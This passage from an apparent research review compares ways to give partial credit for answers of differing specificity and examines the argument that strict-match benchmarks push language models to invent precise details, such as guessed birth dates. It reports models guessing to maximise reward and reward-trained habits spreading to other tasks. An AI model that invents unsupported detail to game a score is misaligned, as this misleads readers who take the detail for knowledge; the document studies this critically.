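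For dates, they set A to 1,000 years and F to one day. Naming the year narrows 1,000 years to one, so A/B is 1,000. Naming the day narrows 365,000 days to one, so A/F is 365,000. The gain for a correct year is log 1,000 / log 365,000, or 6.91/12.81 = 0.54. The same calculation gives the gains for the other levels. The table also gives the gain in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities.

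| Correct answer | Range left open | Bits supplied | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 100 years | 3.3 | 0.180 |
| Decade | 10 years | 6.6 | 0.360 |
| Year | 1 year | 10.0 | 0.539 |
| Season | 3 months | 12.0 | 0.648 |
| Month | 1 month | 13.6 | 0.733 |
| Day | 1 day | 18.5 | 1.000 |

On this scale, "1958" carries slightly more than half the information in "1 December 1958", because going from a millennium to a year narrows the range 1,000-fold, while going from the year to the day narrows it only 365-fold. The value of a year stays the same if someone adds or removes the season as a level, unlike its position in a list of levels.

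The gain depends on the starting range. Anyone who knows that Bils is a present-day economist already knows roughly when he was born. If the starting range is one century instead of ten, the gain for a correct year falls from 0.54 to 0.44, and the gain for a decade from 0.36 to 0.22. The gain for "the twentieth century" falls from 0.18 to 0, which makes that answer as trivial as "Earth". A fixed range of 1,000 years therefore gives credit for some answers that the asker could have supplied.

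The scale also treats the exact day as the most specific answer for every person, even when nobody knows their exact date of birth. If historians can place a birth only within a century, an answer that gives the right century is as specific as the evidence allows, but it earns 0.18.

For places, Ellinger and Groh count the 1,092 cities in their data. A correct continent leaves about 307 possible cities on average, a country 32 and a region 4. The gains are 0.181 for a continent, 0.505 for a country, 0.796 for a region and 1 for a city. Because these are averages for each level, a tiny country gets the same score as a huge one. The calculation also assumes that all cities are equally likely birthplaces and all days equally likely birthdays. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their scores don't account for such differences in context.

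To discourage guessing, they combine the gain with a penalty. A correct answer scores its gain, G, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is pG − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than 1/(1 + G). A country is worth naming only if it is more than 66 per cent likely to be right, and a century only if it is more than 85 per cent likely. This discourages vague answers, because the less informative an answer is, the more likely it must be to be correct for its expected score to exceed that of abstaining.

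The size of the penalty for errors is a separate choice, and it can change which model scores higher. On dates, when errors scored 0, the original Qwen3.5-9B narrowly beat a version trained to adjust its level of detail, 59.0 to 57.0 (the maximum is 100). When errors scored −1, the trained version won 37.5 to 20.0.

Even with the penalty, the measure can give too much credit for a guess like "Russia". Suppose a person's name alone makes Russia 70 per cent likely. Learning that the guess is right then gives only log2(1/0.7), or about half a bit. The formula ignores the name and treats 1,092 cities as equally likely, so it awards about 5 bits for a correct country. At 70 per cent, the guess has a slightly positive expected score, although it adds little to what the asker could infer from the name. It would be better to start from the answers that seem plausible given the whole question, but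 someone would then have to estimate how likely each one is.

### The number of things that fit a claim

Ellinger and Groh count the possible answers to a question. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, instead count the people or things of which a claim is true. For "Alan Turing was born in London", they ask how many people were born in London. If E is the number of all people and E(c) is the number who fit claim c, the information in the claim is

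I(c) = 1 − log E(c) / log E.

This equals log(E/E(c)) / log E, so it has the form of the previous measure, with a single person as the finest level. The score is 0 for a claim that fits everyone, such as "Turing is a person", and 1 for a claim that fits only one thing, such as "Paris is the capital of France" when the candidates are cities.

The counts come from Wikidata, which listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70 per cent of the claim's information. For a longer text, Goren and colleagues add up the scores of its claims and calculate what share of the original total remains after some claims have become less specific.

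Goren and colleagues object that GRANOLA's score is relative, because it compares only alternative answers to the same question. Their own score puts unrelated claims, such as a birthplace and a profession, on the same scale. It also applies to whole biographies, which have no lists of acceptable answers.

However, the score depends on what a measure counts. Under Ellinger and Groh's measure, "London" earns the maximum of 1 because it names a city, the finest level. Under this one it earns 0.39, and a village would earn more because fewer people come from it. That makes sense if the purpose is to identify a person, since a rare birthplace rules out more people. It makes less sense as a grade for "Where was she born?", which "London" answers as fully as the name of a village does.

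The counts are also rough. Wikidata covers only a small and uneven part of humanity, and Goren and colleagues concede that treating everyone in it as equally likely is a simplification. They compared their scores for 100 claims with scores based on a person's independent estimates of the same numbers. The correlation was 0.80, and the two scores were within 0.05 of each other for half of the claims. But the average difference was 0.11, about the same as the gap between "born in London" and "born in England". An AI system that searched the web produced nearly the same scores as the person for all 100 claims, which suggests that most of the error comes from the database rather than from disagreement about what to count. The measure is therefore better suited to averages over many claims than to grading a single answer.

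### A score that needs no reference

Granuscore scores any phrase from 0 to 100 using only the text, whereas the first three measures need a list of answers, a hierarchy or a database. Coarser phrases score higher. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

Ellinger and colleagues start with a language model trained on WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The model places each phrase at a point inside a ball, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones near the edge. The distance from the centre, d, is the main signal. The program also compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference entities, chosen at random from Wikidata, and records how similar and how distant each one is. A set of decision trees, trained on the GRANOLA lists,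 turns all these numbers into a raw score. In outline,

Granuscore = percentile of f(d, comparisons with the 999 entities),

where f stands for the trained decision trees and the percentile is the phrase's rank among about 119,000 WordNet nouns. For a sentence, the program averages the scores of the phrases in it.

On questions held out from training, Granuscore correctly ordered 89.0 per cent of pairs of answers to the same question. It correctly ordered 83.8 per cent of pairs that could come from different questions, such as "skateboarder" and "California". Distance from the centre alone achieved 87.9 and 80.8 per cent, so the comparisons and decision trees add only a little. Counting words did no better than chance.

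The right order in this test came from GRANOLA's machine-written lists, however, and the decision trees had learned from lists of the same kind. Ellinger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the scores directly with human judgments of granularity. Ellinger and Groh later did, using 162 pairs of answers that people had been able to rank or had judged equally detailed. Each method had to say whether the second answer was coarser, finer or equally detailed:

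| Method | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Granuscore | 58.0% | 0.26 |
| Word count | 64.2% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore and word count | 69.8% | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Luna with written instructions | 75.3% | 0.57 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. People judged 80 of the 162 pairs equally detailed, so a method that always answered "equal" would have agreed with them 49 per cent of the time. Granuscore did only modestly better than that, and worse than counting words. The best fit for the combined method gave word count a weight of 0.7 and Granuscore 0.3.

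One possible reason is that people count extra facts as detail. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" adds a fact to "The skateboarder won the competition", but it doesn't describe the skateboarder or the competition more specifically. Granuscore aims to measure only how specific the description is, while a word count also increases with the extra fact. Ellinger and Groh could not tell how much this explains the result.

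Granuscore is useful for comparing the general style of many answers, but it is a poor basis for partial credit. It doesn't take the question into account, so it can't measure whether a specific phrase is relevant to what the asker wanted to know. It also doesn't measure truth, so a grader would have to check that separately.

### How well people agree

The human judgments in that comparison were uncertain. Ellinger and Groh showed two annotators 200 pairs of answers, each with one answer from an original model and one from its fine-tuned version. The annotators worked independently and ignored whether the answers were true. For each pair, they chose one of five options: the first answer is finer, the second is finer, both are equally fine, at least one abstains, or the two are not comparable. They chose the same option for 68 per cent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.55, conventionally considered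 moderate agreement.

They then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. Of the 200 pairs, 82 had a finer and a coarser answer, 80 were equally detailed, 17 included an abstention, and 21 were not comparable, so about one pair in ten had no order.

With only two annotators, the figure is a rough estimate, but it suggests a limit on partial credit for open-ended answers. If two careful readers often disagree about which answer is more detailed, the difference between a score of 0.5 and one of 0.6 means little. The pairs were full-sentence answers to varied factual questions, including some about common misconceptions, so the figure does not mean that people would disagree about "1958" and "1 December 1958". For dates, the calendar settles which answer is more specific, and the main uncertainty is which starting range to use.

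### What the detail is worth

None of the four measures accounts for how the answer will be used. Someone planning an event for Mohammed Racim's birthday would find "24 June" far more useful than "1896". But "24 June" with no year leaves 1,000 possible days in a 1,000-year range, so Ellinger and Groh's formula would give it 0.46, less than the 0.54 for "1896".

Extra detail can also add nothing useful. Knowing that Mark Bils was born in the 1950s is enough to tell whether he could vote in the American presidential election of 1980. The decade, the year and the full date are therefore equally useful here, but the formula gives them 0.36, 0.54 and 1. It gives "the twentieth century" 0.18, although that answer doesn't help at all. An answer often goes from useless to fully useful once it is specific enough to settle a decision, while the information in it rises smoothly with detail.

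Goren and colleagues accept that more reliable text is not always more useful, and say that fields such as medicine and law need their own measures. They asked judges which was more useful overall, the original response or a less specific version. The judges usually preferred the less specific version, but for responses by GPT-5.2 they usually preferred the original.

Some correct answers cannot be ordered by specificity because neither implies the other. "An economist" and "an Austrian", for example, may both describe the same man. GRANOLA can store both at the same level, but they then get the same credit, even if one narrows the possibilities more. A measure based on counting can give each a number, but the answer with the higher number does not necessarily include all the information in the other. Someone who already knows the man's nationality learns nothing from "an Austrian", even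 if it scores higher.

Counting also gives a value to alternatives such as "York or Bath". That answer leaves two of Ellinger and Groh's 1,092 cities possible, so their formula would give it 0.90 if one of the two is right, compared with 0.505 for a correct country. In practice, they never give such an answer a positive score. A model that earned credit this way could list several guesses whenever it was unsure, which is a reason for caution, but the formula already lowers the answer's value with each added city. A list of 32 cities would be worth the same 0.505 as a country, and a list of all 1,092 would be worth nothing.

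## The argument that strict matching rewards false precision

Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that someone was born in 1958 and has only a slight leaning towards one particular day. It can answer "1958", guess a day, or decline. Under strict matching, only the guess can score. This is the starting point of an argument that strict matching teaches models to state more detail than they know. The argument has five premises:

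1. The grader gives nothing for a coarser answer.
2. The model has some chance of hitting the detailed answer.
3. Training moves the model towards whatever scores well.
4. The habit carries over to ordinary use.
5. Readers take detail as a sign of knowledge.

Suppose a question asks for a full date and a model knows only the year. If the grader gives "1958" no credit, the same as a wrong date, the model maximizes its expected score by guessing the day, as long as the guess has some chance of being right. Whether models learn to guess this way, and whether they also do it outside tests, are empirical questions. The argument also assumes that readers will believe an invented day, since otherwise it would not mislead them.

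The best-known argument of this kind comes from Kalai and colleagues, who in a 2025 paper compare language models to students who bluff in written exams. They note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". But their formal analysis covers only the choice between guessing and saying "I don't know", so it would have to be extended to cover less specific answers like "autumn" or "1958".

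### The expected score of an answer

Let p be the chance that the model's best answer at some level of detail is correct, w the credit for a correct answer at that level, and c the penalty for a wrong one. The answer gains w with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

pw − (1 − p)c = p(w + c) − c.

An abstention scores 0, so the model maximises its score by choosing the level with the highest expected score, or by abstaining if every level's expected score is negative.

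Under strict matching without a penalty, w is 1 at the reference's level of detail and 0 at every coarser level, and c is 0. The detailed guess then has an expected score of p, and every other response has an expected score of 0, even if the model gives only the year and is 99 per cent sure of it. The detailed guess therefore has the highest expected score, however small p is.

With partial credit and no penalty, a coarser answer has an expected score of pw. It beats the detailed guess when

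w > (chance of the detailed answer) / (chance of the coarser answer).

If a model has a 15 per cent chance of getting the day right and a 90 per cent chance of getting the year right, "1958" is the better answer whenever the year alone earns more than 1/6 of full credit. If the chances are 80 and 95 per cent, the year alone must earn more than 0.84 of full credit to be the better answer. Moderate partial credit therefore discourages a model from guessing the day but still lets it benefit from giving the day when it probably knows it.

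A penalty for errors lowers the credit that the coarser answer needs to beat the guess, because the guess is wrong more often. But with a penalty, the coarser answer must also beat abstaining. This requires its credit, w, to be greater than c(1 − p)/p, where c is the penalty and p is the coarser answer's chance of being right. If the penalty is 1 and the chance of being right is 90 per cent, w must be greater than about 0.11.

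The following table compares four grading rules for a model, using invented but plausible chances of being correct at four levels of detail. With λ = 0.5, GRANOLA's weights give credits of 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22 for answers ranging from the day to the decade. Ellinger and Groh's information gain gives 1, 0.73, 0.54 and 0.36 for the same answers.

| Answer | Chance of being correct | Strict | Strict, penalty 1 | GRANOLA, λ = 0.5 | Information gain, penalty 1 |
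|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.70 | 0.15 | −0.70 |
| Month | 0.35 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.21 | −0.39 |
| Year | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Decade | 0.97 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | | day | abstain | year | year |

The model has the same information in every column, but its best choice ranges from giving a full date to abstaining. The column for strict matching with a penalty uses a score of 0 for a true but less specific answer. If the grader instead marks that answer as an error, it scores −1, and abstaining wins by a wider margin.

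### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues show in Observation 1 that abstaining is never the best choice under a binary grader, which gives every response either 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to which responses the grader will accept. The grader accepts at least one response, and there are finitely many candidates, so at least one candidate has a positive chance of being accepted. That candidate has a positive expected score, while an abstention always scores 0.

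The result also applies to better models. Search tools help, but models still have an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some real-world questions are unanswerable.

The only fact about abstentions that the proof uses is that they always score 0, so it applies equally to "1958" if it is clear that the grader requires a day. Often this isn't clear, because the question doesn't specify the level of detail. Even then, strict matching favours detail, because adding a day can raise the score but can't lower it. If the reference is a year, "22 March 1958" passes just as "1958" does, and if the reference is a day, only a full date can pass.

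Observation 1 identifies the best choice but not how much better it is. A random guess at a birthday the model has never seen earns 1/365, or about 0.003 points, on average, which may be too little to teach anything. If the model makes 16 such guesses during training, there is about a 96 per cent chance that all of them miss. Every response then earns 0, so the rewards don't favour guessing over declining. The incentive to guess is stronger for half-known facts, like the day with a 15 per cent chance of being right, and a coarser answer would be most useful for those same facts.

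Some benchmark scores, such as SimpleQA's F1, discourage unlikely guesses without an explicit penalty. F1 is 2C/(2N − U) for C correct answers and U unattempted questions out of N. Replacing an abstention with a guess that has probability p of being correct changes the expected score to 2(C + p)/(2N − U + 1), which is higher only if p is more than half the current score. A model that scores 50 per cent should guess only when its chance is above 25 per cent, so it should not guess the day in the example. But it still gains nothing by giving the year, because "1958" scores the same as "I don't know" if the grader marks it as not attempted, and lower if the grader marks it as incorrect.

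### From a score to a habit

A score can shape a model as a training reward or, more slowly, when developers compare several versions on a benchmark and keep the best one. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes the two and notes that changing a benchmark's scoring affects training directly only where the benchmark also supplies the training questions.

The slower route is central to a revised version of the 2025 paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that developers optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. If so, a benchmark that rewards guessing can make models guess more even if nobody trains on it.

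To find out how common such benchmarks are, both versions examine ten that featured in four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know":

| Kind of grading | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR |
| Multiple choice or exact match | BBH |
| Equivalence to a mathematical answer | MATH, Omni-MATH |
| Multiple choice or equivalence | Humanity's Last Exam |
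| Automatic checks of instructions or code | IFEval, SWE-bench |

This is good evidence that benchmarks penalize abstention, but weaker evidence that they penalize less specific answers. Multiple-choice questions usually don't offer a less specific option, and a software patch either passes its tests or fails them. Few of these benchmarks consist mainly of questions that a model could truthfully answer with a year instead of a day.

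WildBench, the tenth, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" may score only 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user, while a reply with factual errors may score 5 or 6. The rubric also assigns 5 or 6 to replies that are missing key information. A true answer that leaves out the day could therefore get the same rating as a false one with an invented day.

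Models could also learn to invent dates before anyone grades them, in which case strict matching would preserve or strengthen the habit rather than create it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Sentences that begin "She was born on" usually continue with a full date, so the model learns to supply one even for people whose birthdays it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

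Other accounts add further causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists scoring alongside the limits of what computers can calculate and training on human preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) names four sources of false statements, including right-or-wrong grading, and argues that such statements are mathematically inevitable. Its theorems explain why no model can answer every question correctly, but not why a model names a day when it could name a year or decline to answer. Still, with so many possible causes, finding false precision in a model is not evidence that strict matching caused it.

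A different objection is that developers have already made models more willing to abstain without any change to the main benchmarks. Ravikumar takes this objection seriously, and two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA illustrate it:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini on this test, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the pair as an example of how measuring accuracy rewards guessing. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini despite its lower score, so benchmarks evidently influence developers' decisions without determining them. Ravikumar replies that training for honesty reduces the problem without removing it. That is a reasonable reading, but it gives up the claim that benchmarks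 must change before models can improve.

### From tests to ordinary use

Kalai and colleagues suggest that language models are always in "test-taking" mode, whereas students who guess in an exam know they are taking one. A test question such as "When was Mark Bils born?" looks just like a user's question, so a model can distinguish the two only if the prompt contains some other clue.

Some test prompts, such as Epoch AI's, ask models for their single best guess. Both sides then understand an answer like "22 March 1958" as a guess, so a wrong day is not false precision in the sense that matters here, and such a test can't show that a model overclaims. But this defence covers only prompts that ask for a guess. If a developer rewards full dates in training without saying that guesses are welcome, the model gets the same reward for guessing, with no sign that ordinary conversation has different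 rules.

At least one model can guess when told to and decline to answer at other times. Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA with an added statement that only fully correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then left 1.5 per cent of the questions unanswered, down from 63.2 per cent. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent under the same instructions. The test covered only whole answers, so it does not show whether GPT-5-mini would also give a year it knows well and leave out a day it is unsure of.

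Some evidence also suggests that habits learned on one task spread to others. Ravikumar describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made models more likely to call software tools that were not available. The problems involved no tools, so Ravikumar infers that the models had learned to produce an answer whatever the circumstances. Calling a missing tool is very different from adding a guessed day to a year, and the experiments did not test whether precise guessing spreads, but they make it more plausible that it would.

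### What readers infer from detail

In Grice's example of the friend in the South of France, a vague reply suggests that the speaker doesn't know the town. By the same reasoning, a speaker who names the town seems to know it. A reader who applies this to a language model will take "22 March 1958" as a sign that the model has learned the date.

The false date still contains the correct year, so it does no harm to a reader who needs only the year, but someone who copies the whole date into a biography will repeat the error. Nothing in the date shows the reader that the year has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the day only 15 per cent. The harm would be smaller if readers had learned to distrust exact figures from language models, though they might then also distrust the dates that a model reliably gets right.

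A model could avoid misleading anyone by adding a hedge. SimpleQA's grader gives "probably 22 March 1958" the same score as the bare date, so strict matching with such a grader rewards giving the detail but not hiding the doubt. If the day is right, "She was born in 1958, possibly on 22 March" would also be marked correct, and the reader would know which part to rely on. This is a serious objection to any claim that strict matching forces models to be dishonest.

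But although a hedge doesn't lower the score, it doesn't raise it, so grading gives the model no reason to add "possibly". Whether the model adds it will depend on other influences on training. If people who rate responses prefer confident ones, for instance, the model may drop the hedge and still name a specific day. Some prompts also rule out hedging. Kalai and colleagues asked for Adam Kalai's birthday in the form DD-MM, which excludes both "possibly" and "autumn", though the model could still have declined to answer.

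Spelling out the uncertainty can produce an answer that is honest but absurd, such as Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". A detail with so little support is better left out, but under strict matching, a model that leaves it out loses its only chance of a point.

### Confidence targets and the lost year

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty, the expected score for answering is positive exactly when the probability of being correct is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent, and 9 for 90 per cent. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2 for the 75 per cent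 target.) Some human exams, including India's JEE, also penalise wrong answers and tell candidates the penalty in advance.

Penalties for errors are an old idea, but graders usually apply them without stating them to the model. Stating the penalty matters because the right degree of caution depends on it. A model that isn't given the penalty has to apply the same degree of caution to every test, which will be wrong for some of them.

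The 2026 version calls such questions "open rubric" and tests whether they would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the prompt stated a penalty equivalent to 1 point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also raised the other three models' scores.

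The models knew the penalty but still were not cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Ravikumar found a similar pattern by applying penalties to the published SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024, although those models had not been told about a penalty. With a penalty of 1, GPT-4o dropped from second place to sixth, and a model that never answered would have beaten all eight.

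Confidence targets can therefore deter a model from inventing a day, but they don't reward it for giving only the correct year. In the worked example, the model has a 15 per cent chance of getting the day right. Its best choice is to guess the day if the target is below 15 per cent, and to say "I don't know" if the target is higher. "1958" is never the best choice, because it never earns credit. With the higher target, the asker avoids a day that is probably wrong but also doesn't get the year, in which the model has 90 per cent confidence.

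Under one form of the open rubric, giving only the year can score lower than abstaining. This form replaces the penalty for errors with a reward of t for abstaining, and errors score 0. With a target t of 75 per cent, "I don't know" earns 0.75, while "1958" earns 0 if the grader marks it incorrect, even though it is true.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out some ways to signal uncertainty, such as omitting details. They call the division of answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". The 2026 version describes the three categories as deliberately simple. Ravikumar names partial answers as a separate category but proposes no score for them.

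"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes behavioural calibration as requiring a model to give "the most useful response in which it is at least t confident". That response can be a year instead of a full date, so the idea is broader than the paper's scoring rule. To reward the year, the instructions would have to state the credit it earns as well as the penalty for errors.

Even then, stating the scoring rules would help only partly. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to real use. A model that needs the prompt to explain the scoring before it will give just the year has not learned when an ordinary reader would prefer that answer.

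### Partial credit that rewards vagueness

Partial credit can create the opposite problem by rewarding vagueness. If every true answer earns full credit, the coarsest answer is always the best choice, because a coarser answer is at least as likely to be right. In the example, the decade would score 0.97 and the year 0.90, and "the twentieth century" would score at least as well as the decade. A grader that passes any "correct but vague" answer creates this incentive.

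A small fixed deduction for less specific answers hardly helps, because it can reward vagueness. Suppose a grader gave every correct but less specific answer 0.85, the credit FactForm gives when its background note doesn't settle the matter. If a model's full date had an 80 per cent chance of being right, giving it would earn 0.80 on average, while "the twentieth century" would earn about 0.85. Used as a training reward, this rule would teach the model to withhold dates that are probably right. The deduction does less harm in FactForm, which is meant for evaluation, but a developer who reused FactForm as a verifier in training would have the same problem.

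Credit has to fall as answers become less informative, and how quickly it falls affects which answer is best. With GRANOLA's weights and the chances in the example, the year is the best choice if λ is between about 0.075 and 0.9. Credit falls so slowly below that range that the decade is the best choice, and so quickly above it that the model should guess the day again. These limits depend on the model's chances of being right, so a λ that suits one question may encourage vagueness or false precision on another.

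The penalty for errors also affects the level of detail. Under the information-gain rule, the year is the best choice with a penalty of 1, but the decade becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 1.9. A penalty that high can be appropriate when acting on a wrong year would cause serious problems, because "the 1950s" may then be the more helpful answer, but it makes the model needlessly vague when the user is just curious.

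If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model again gains by guessing, though it now invents a decade instead of a day. A model that knows almost nothing about a person might have a 20 per cent chance of naming the right decade. With GRANOLA's credit of 0.22 for the decade and no penalty, "the 1950s" has an expected score of 0.04, while "I don't know" scores 0. Under the information-gain rule with a penalty of 1, the same guess has an expected score of −0.73, so the model does better to decline.

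## Detail and accuracy in human judgment and forecasting

A witness asked when an accident happened can say "5:17", "between 5:00 and 5:30" or "in the late afternoon". An economist can forecast inflation of 5 per cent, or of 2 to 20 per cent. Psychologists have studied which kinds of answer people prefer to hear and which they choose to give. Forecasters have developed scoring rules under which people do best by stating a range as wide as their real uncertainty. Neither strict matching nor full credit for every true answer gives them that incentive.

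### Why people may prefer a narrow miss

People judge an error partly by how much precision the speaker claimed. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, imagine two men who arrive at a meeting at 5:15. One had promised to come at "5:00" and the other at "fivish". The first man's lateness seems worse.

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) recounts a later study by the same authors, in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The estimates were "140–150" and "50–300", and respondents were told that the correct number was 159. Although only the wide range contains that number, 90 per cent of respondents preferred the narrow one.

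Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, explain such preferences as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give the formula and its fitted weight of 0.74:

L = |t − m|/g + 0.74 ln g.

Here t is the true value, m the middle of the range and g its width. The first term is the error divided by the width, the second is a penalty for vagueness, and a lower L is better. For "140–150", the error is 14 and the width 10, so L is 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.1. For "50–300", the error is 16 and the width 250, so L is 0.06 + 4.09 = 4.15. The narrow range therefore gets the better score, and most respondents also preferred it.

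A range that misses the truth can even score better on L than a slightly wider one that contains it. If the middle of the range is off by an amount e, L is lowest at a width of e/0.74, or 1.35e. That range extends only 0.68e to each side, so it doesn't reach the true value. With a middle of 145, the best range for the United Nations question is about 136 to 154, but its advantage over a range that just reaches the true value of 159 is tiny.

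The respondents already knew the answer when they chose, so an estimate that left it out could not mislead them. People seem to care more about whether a range is correct when they put a price on it. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students what they would pay for forecasts of a share price, starting from a forecast priced at $30. Other things being equal, the students would pay about $4 more if the range contained the final price, and about $2.50 less for each extra dollar of width. Containing the final price was therefore worth roughly as much to them as making the range $1.70 narrower.

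These preferences matter for language models because developers also train models on people's ratings. If raters prefer a narrow range that misses the true answer to a wide range that contains it, their ratings will encourage unsupported detail even where no grader uses strict matching.

### How people choose what to report

People adjust the level of detail in their answers to what they know. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, describe an earlier study by Fisher of people who had watched a film of a robbery. After 40 days, they reported as much as they had soon after the film, and their reports were still about 90 per cent accurate. They stayed accurate by giving less detail.

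Goldsmith and colleagues tested this choice with 40 general-knowledge questions whose answers were numbers, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell. Students first gave two answers to each question, one within a narrow range (2 years for the Berlin Wall question) and one within a wide range (10 years). They then imagined being an expert witness before a government committee and chose which answer to submit.

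In the first experiment, with 40 students, 32 per cent of the narrow answers and 75 per cent of the wide ones were correct. The students submitted the narrow answer 41 per cent of the time, and 59 per cent of the submitted answers were correct. They chose fairly well, since the narrow answer was correct half the time when they submitted it and would have been correct only 21 per cent of the time when they submitted the wide one.

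In the second experiment, students also rated how likely each answer was to be correct. They tended to give the narrow answer when their confidence in it passed some threshold, and the wide answer otherwise. Confidence in the narrow answer by itself predicted 81 per cent of their choices. Comparing confidence in the two answers, as someone maximising an expected score would, predicted the choices less well.

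The third experiment most resembles training with a reward. A correct wide answer always earned 1 shekel and a wrong answer lost 1. A correct narrow answer earned 2 shekels on half of the questions and 5 on the rest, and the researchers swapped the two sets for half of the students.

| | Narrow answer pays 2 | Narrow answer pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow answers submitted | 19% | 29% |
| Narrow answers submitted that were correct | 65% | 45% |
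| Estimated confidence threshold | 74% | 58% |

Paying more for detail produced more detail, but less of it was correct. Because the researchers assigned the payments at random, this is good evidence that the reward caused the change, at least in people.

The students responded less than the payments justified. At 2 shekels, the narrow answer has the higher expected payment if its chance of being correct is more than two thirds that of the wide answer. At 5 shekels, one third is enough. The ratios that best fitted the students' choices were 0.80 and 0.69, so the students were too cautious at 2 shekels and much too cautious at 5. Reinforcement learning keeps adjusting a model towards whatever gets more reward, so it might produce a larger shift. Strict matching also creates a stronger incentive than this experiment did, because it gives no reward for the wide answer.

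### When no answer is good enough

Sometimes a person knows so little that only an absurdly wide answer would be safe. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) give the example of someone who has no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out and might have to say "sometime between 1880 and 1970" to be reasonably sure of being right. They propose that people also have a minimum standard of informativeness, and would rather give an answer they doubt than one that sounds ridiculous.

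To test this, they let 24 students answer 40 questions with ranges of any width, as if helping a friend. Half of the questions were very hard. The students could have made up for this by giving wider ranges, but only 37 per cent of their answers to the hard questions were correct, compared with 63 per cent for the others. The students knew these answers were weaker, since their average confidence was 60 per cent for the hard questions and 71 per cent for the rest.

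Ackerman and Goldsmith estimated each student's usual confidence threshold from the pattern of their ratings. About 35 per cent of the answers fell below the student's threshold. When another group of students could also reply "don't know", only 17 per cent of their answers fell below it. That group replied "don't know" to 45 per cent of the hard questions and 30 per cent of the easier ones.

An option to abstain reduced unsupported detail even though the students could already answer as vaguely as they liked. This suggests that giving language models credit for coarser answers will not by itself stop them from guessing.

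### Overprecision

In a 2008 paper on overconfidence, Moore and Healy separate three errors that earlier researchers had often confused. People overestimate when they think they did better than they did, overplace themselves when they wrongly think they did better than others, and are overprecise when they are too sure their beliefs are accurate. A student who expects a mark of exactly 60 and gets 75 has underestimated the result but was still overprecise.

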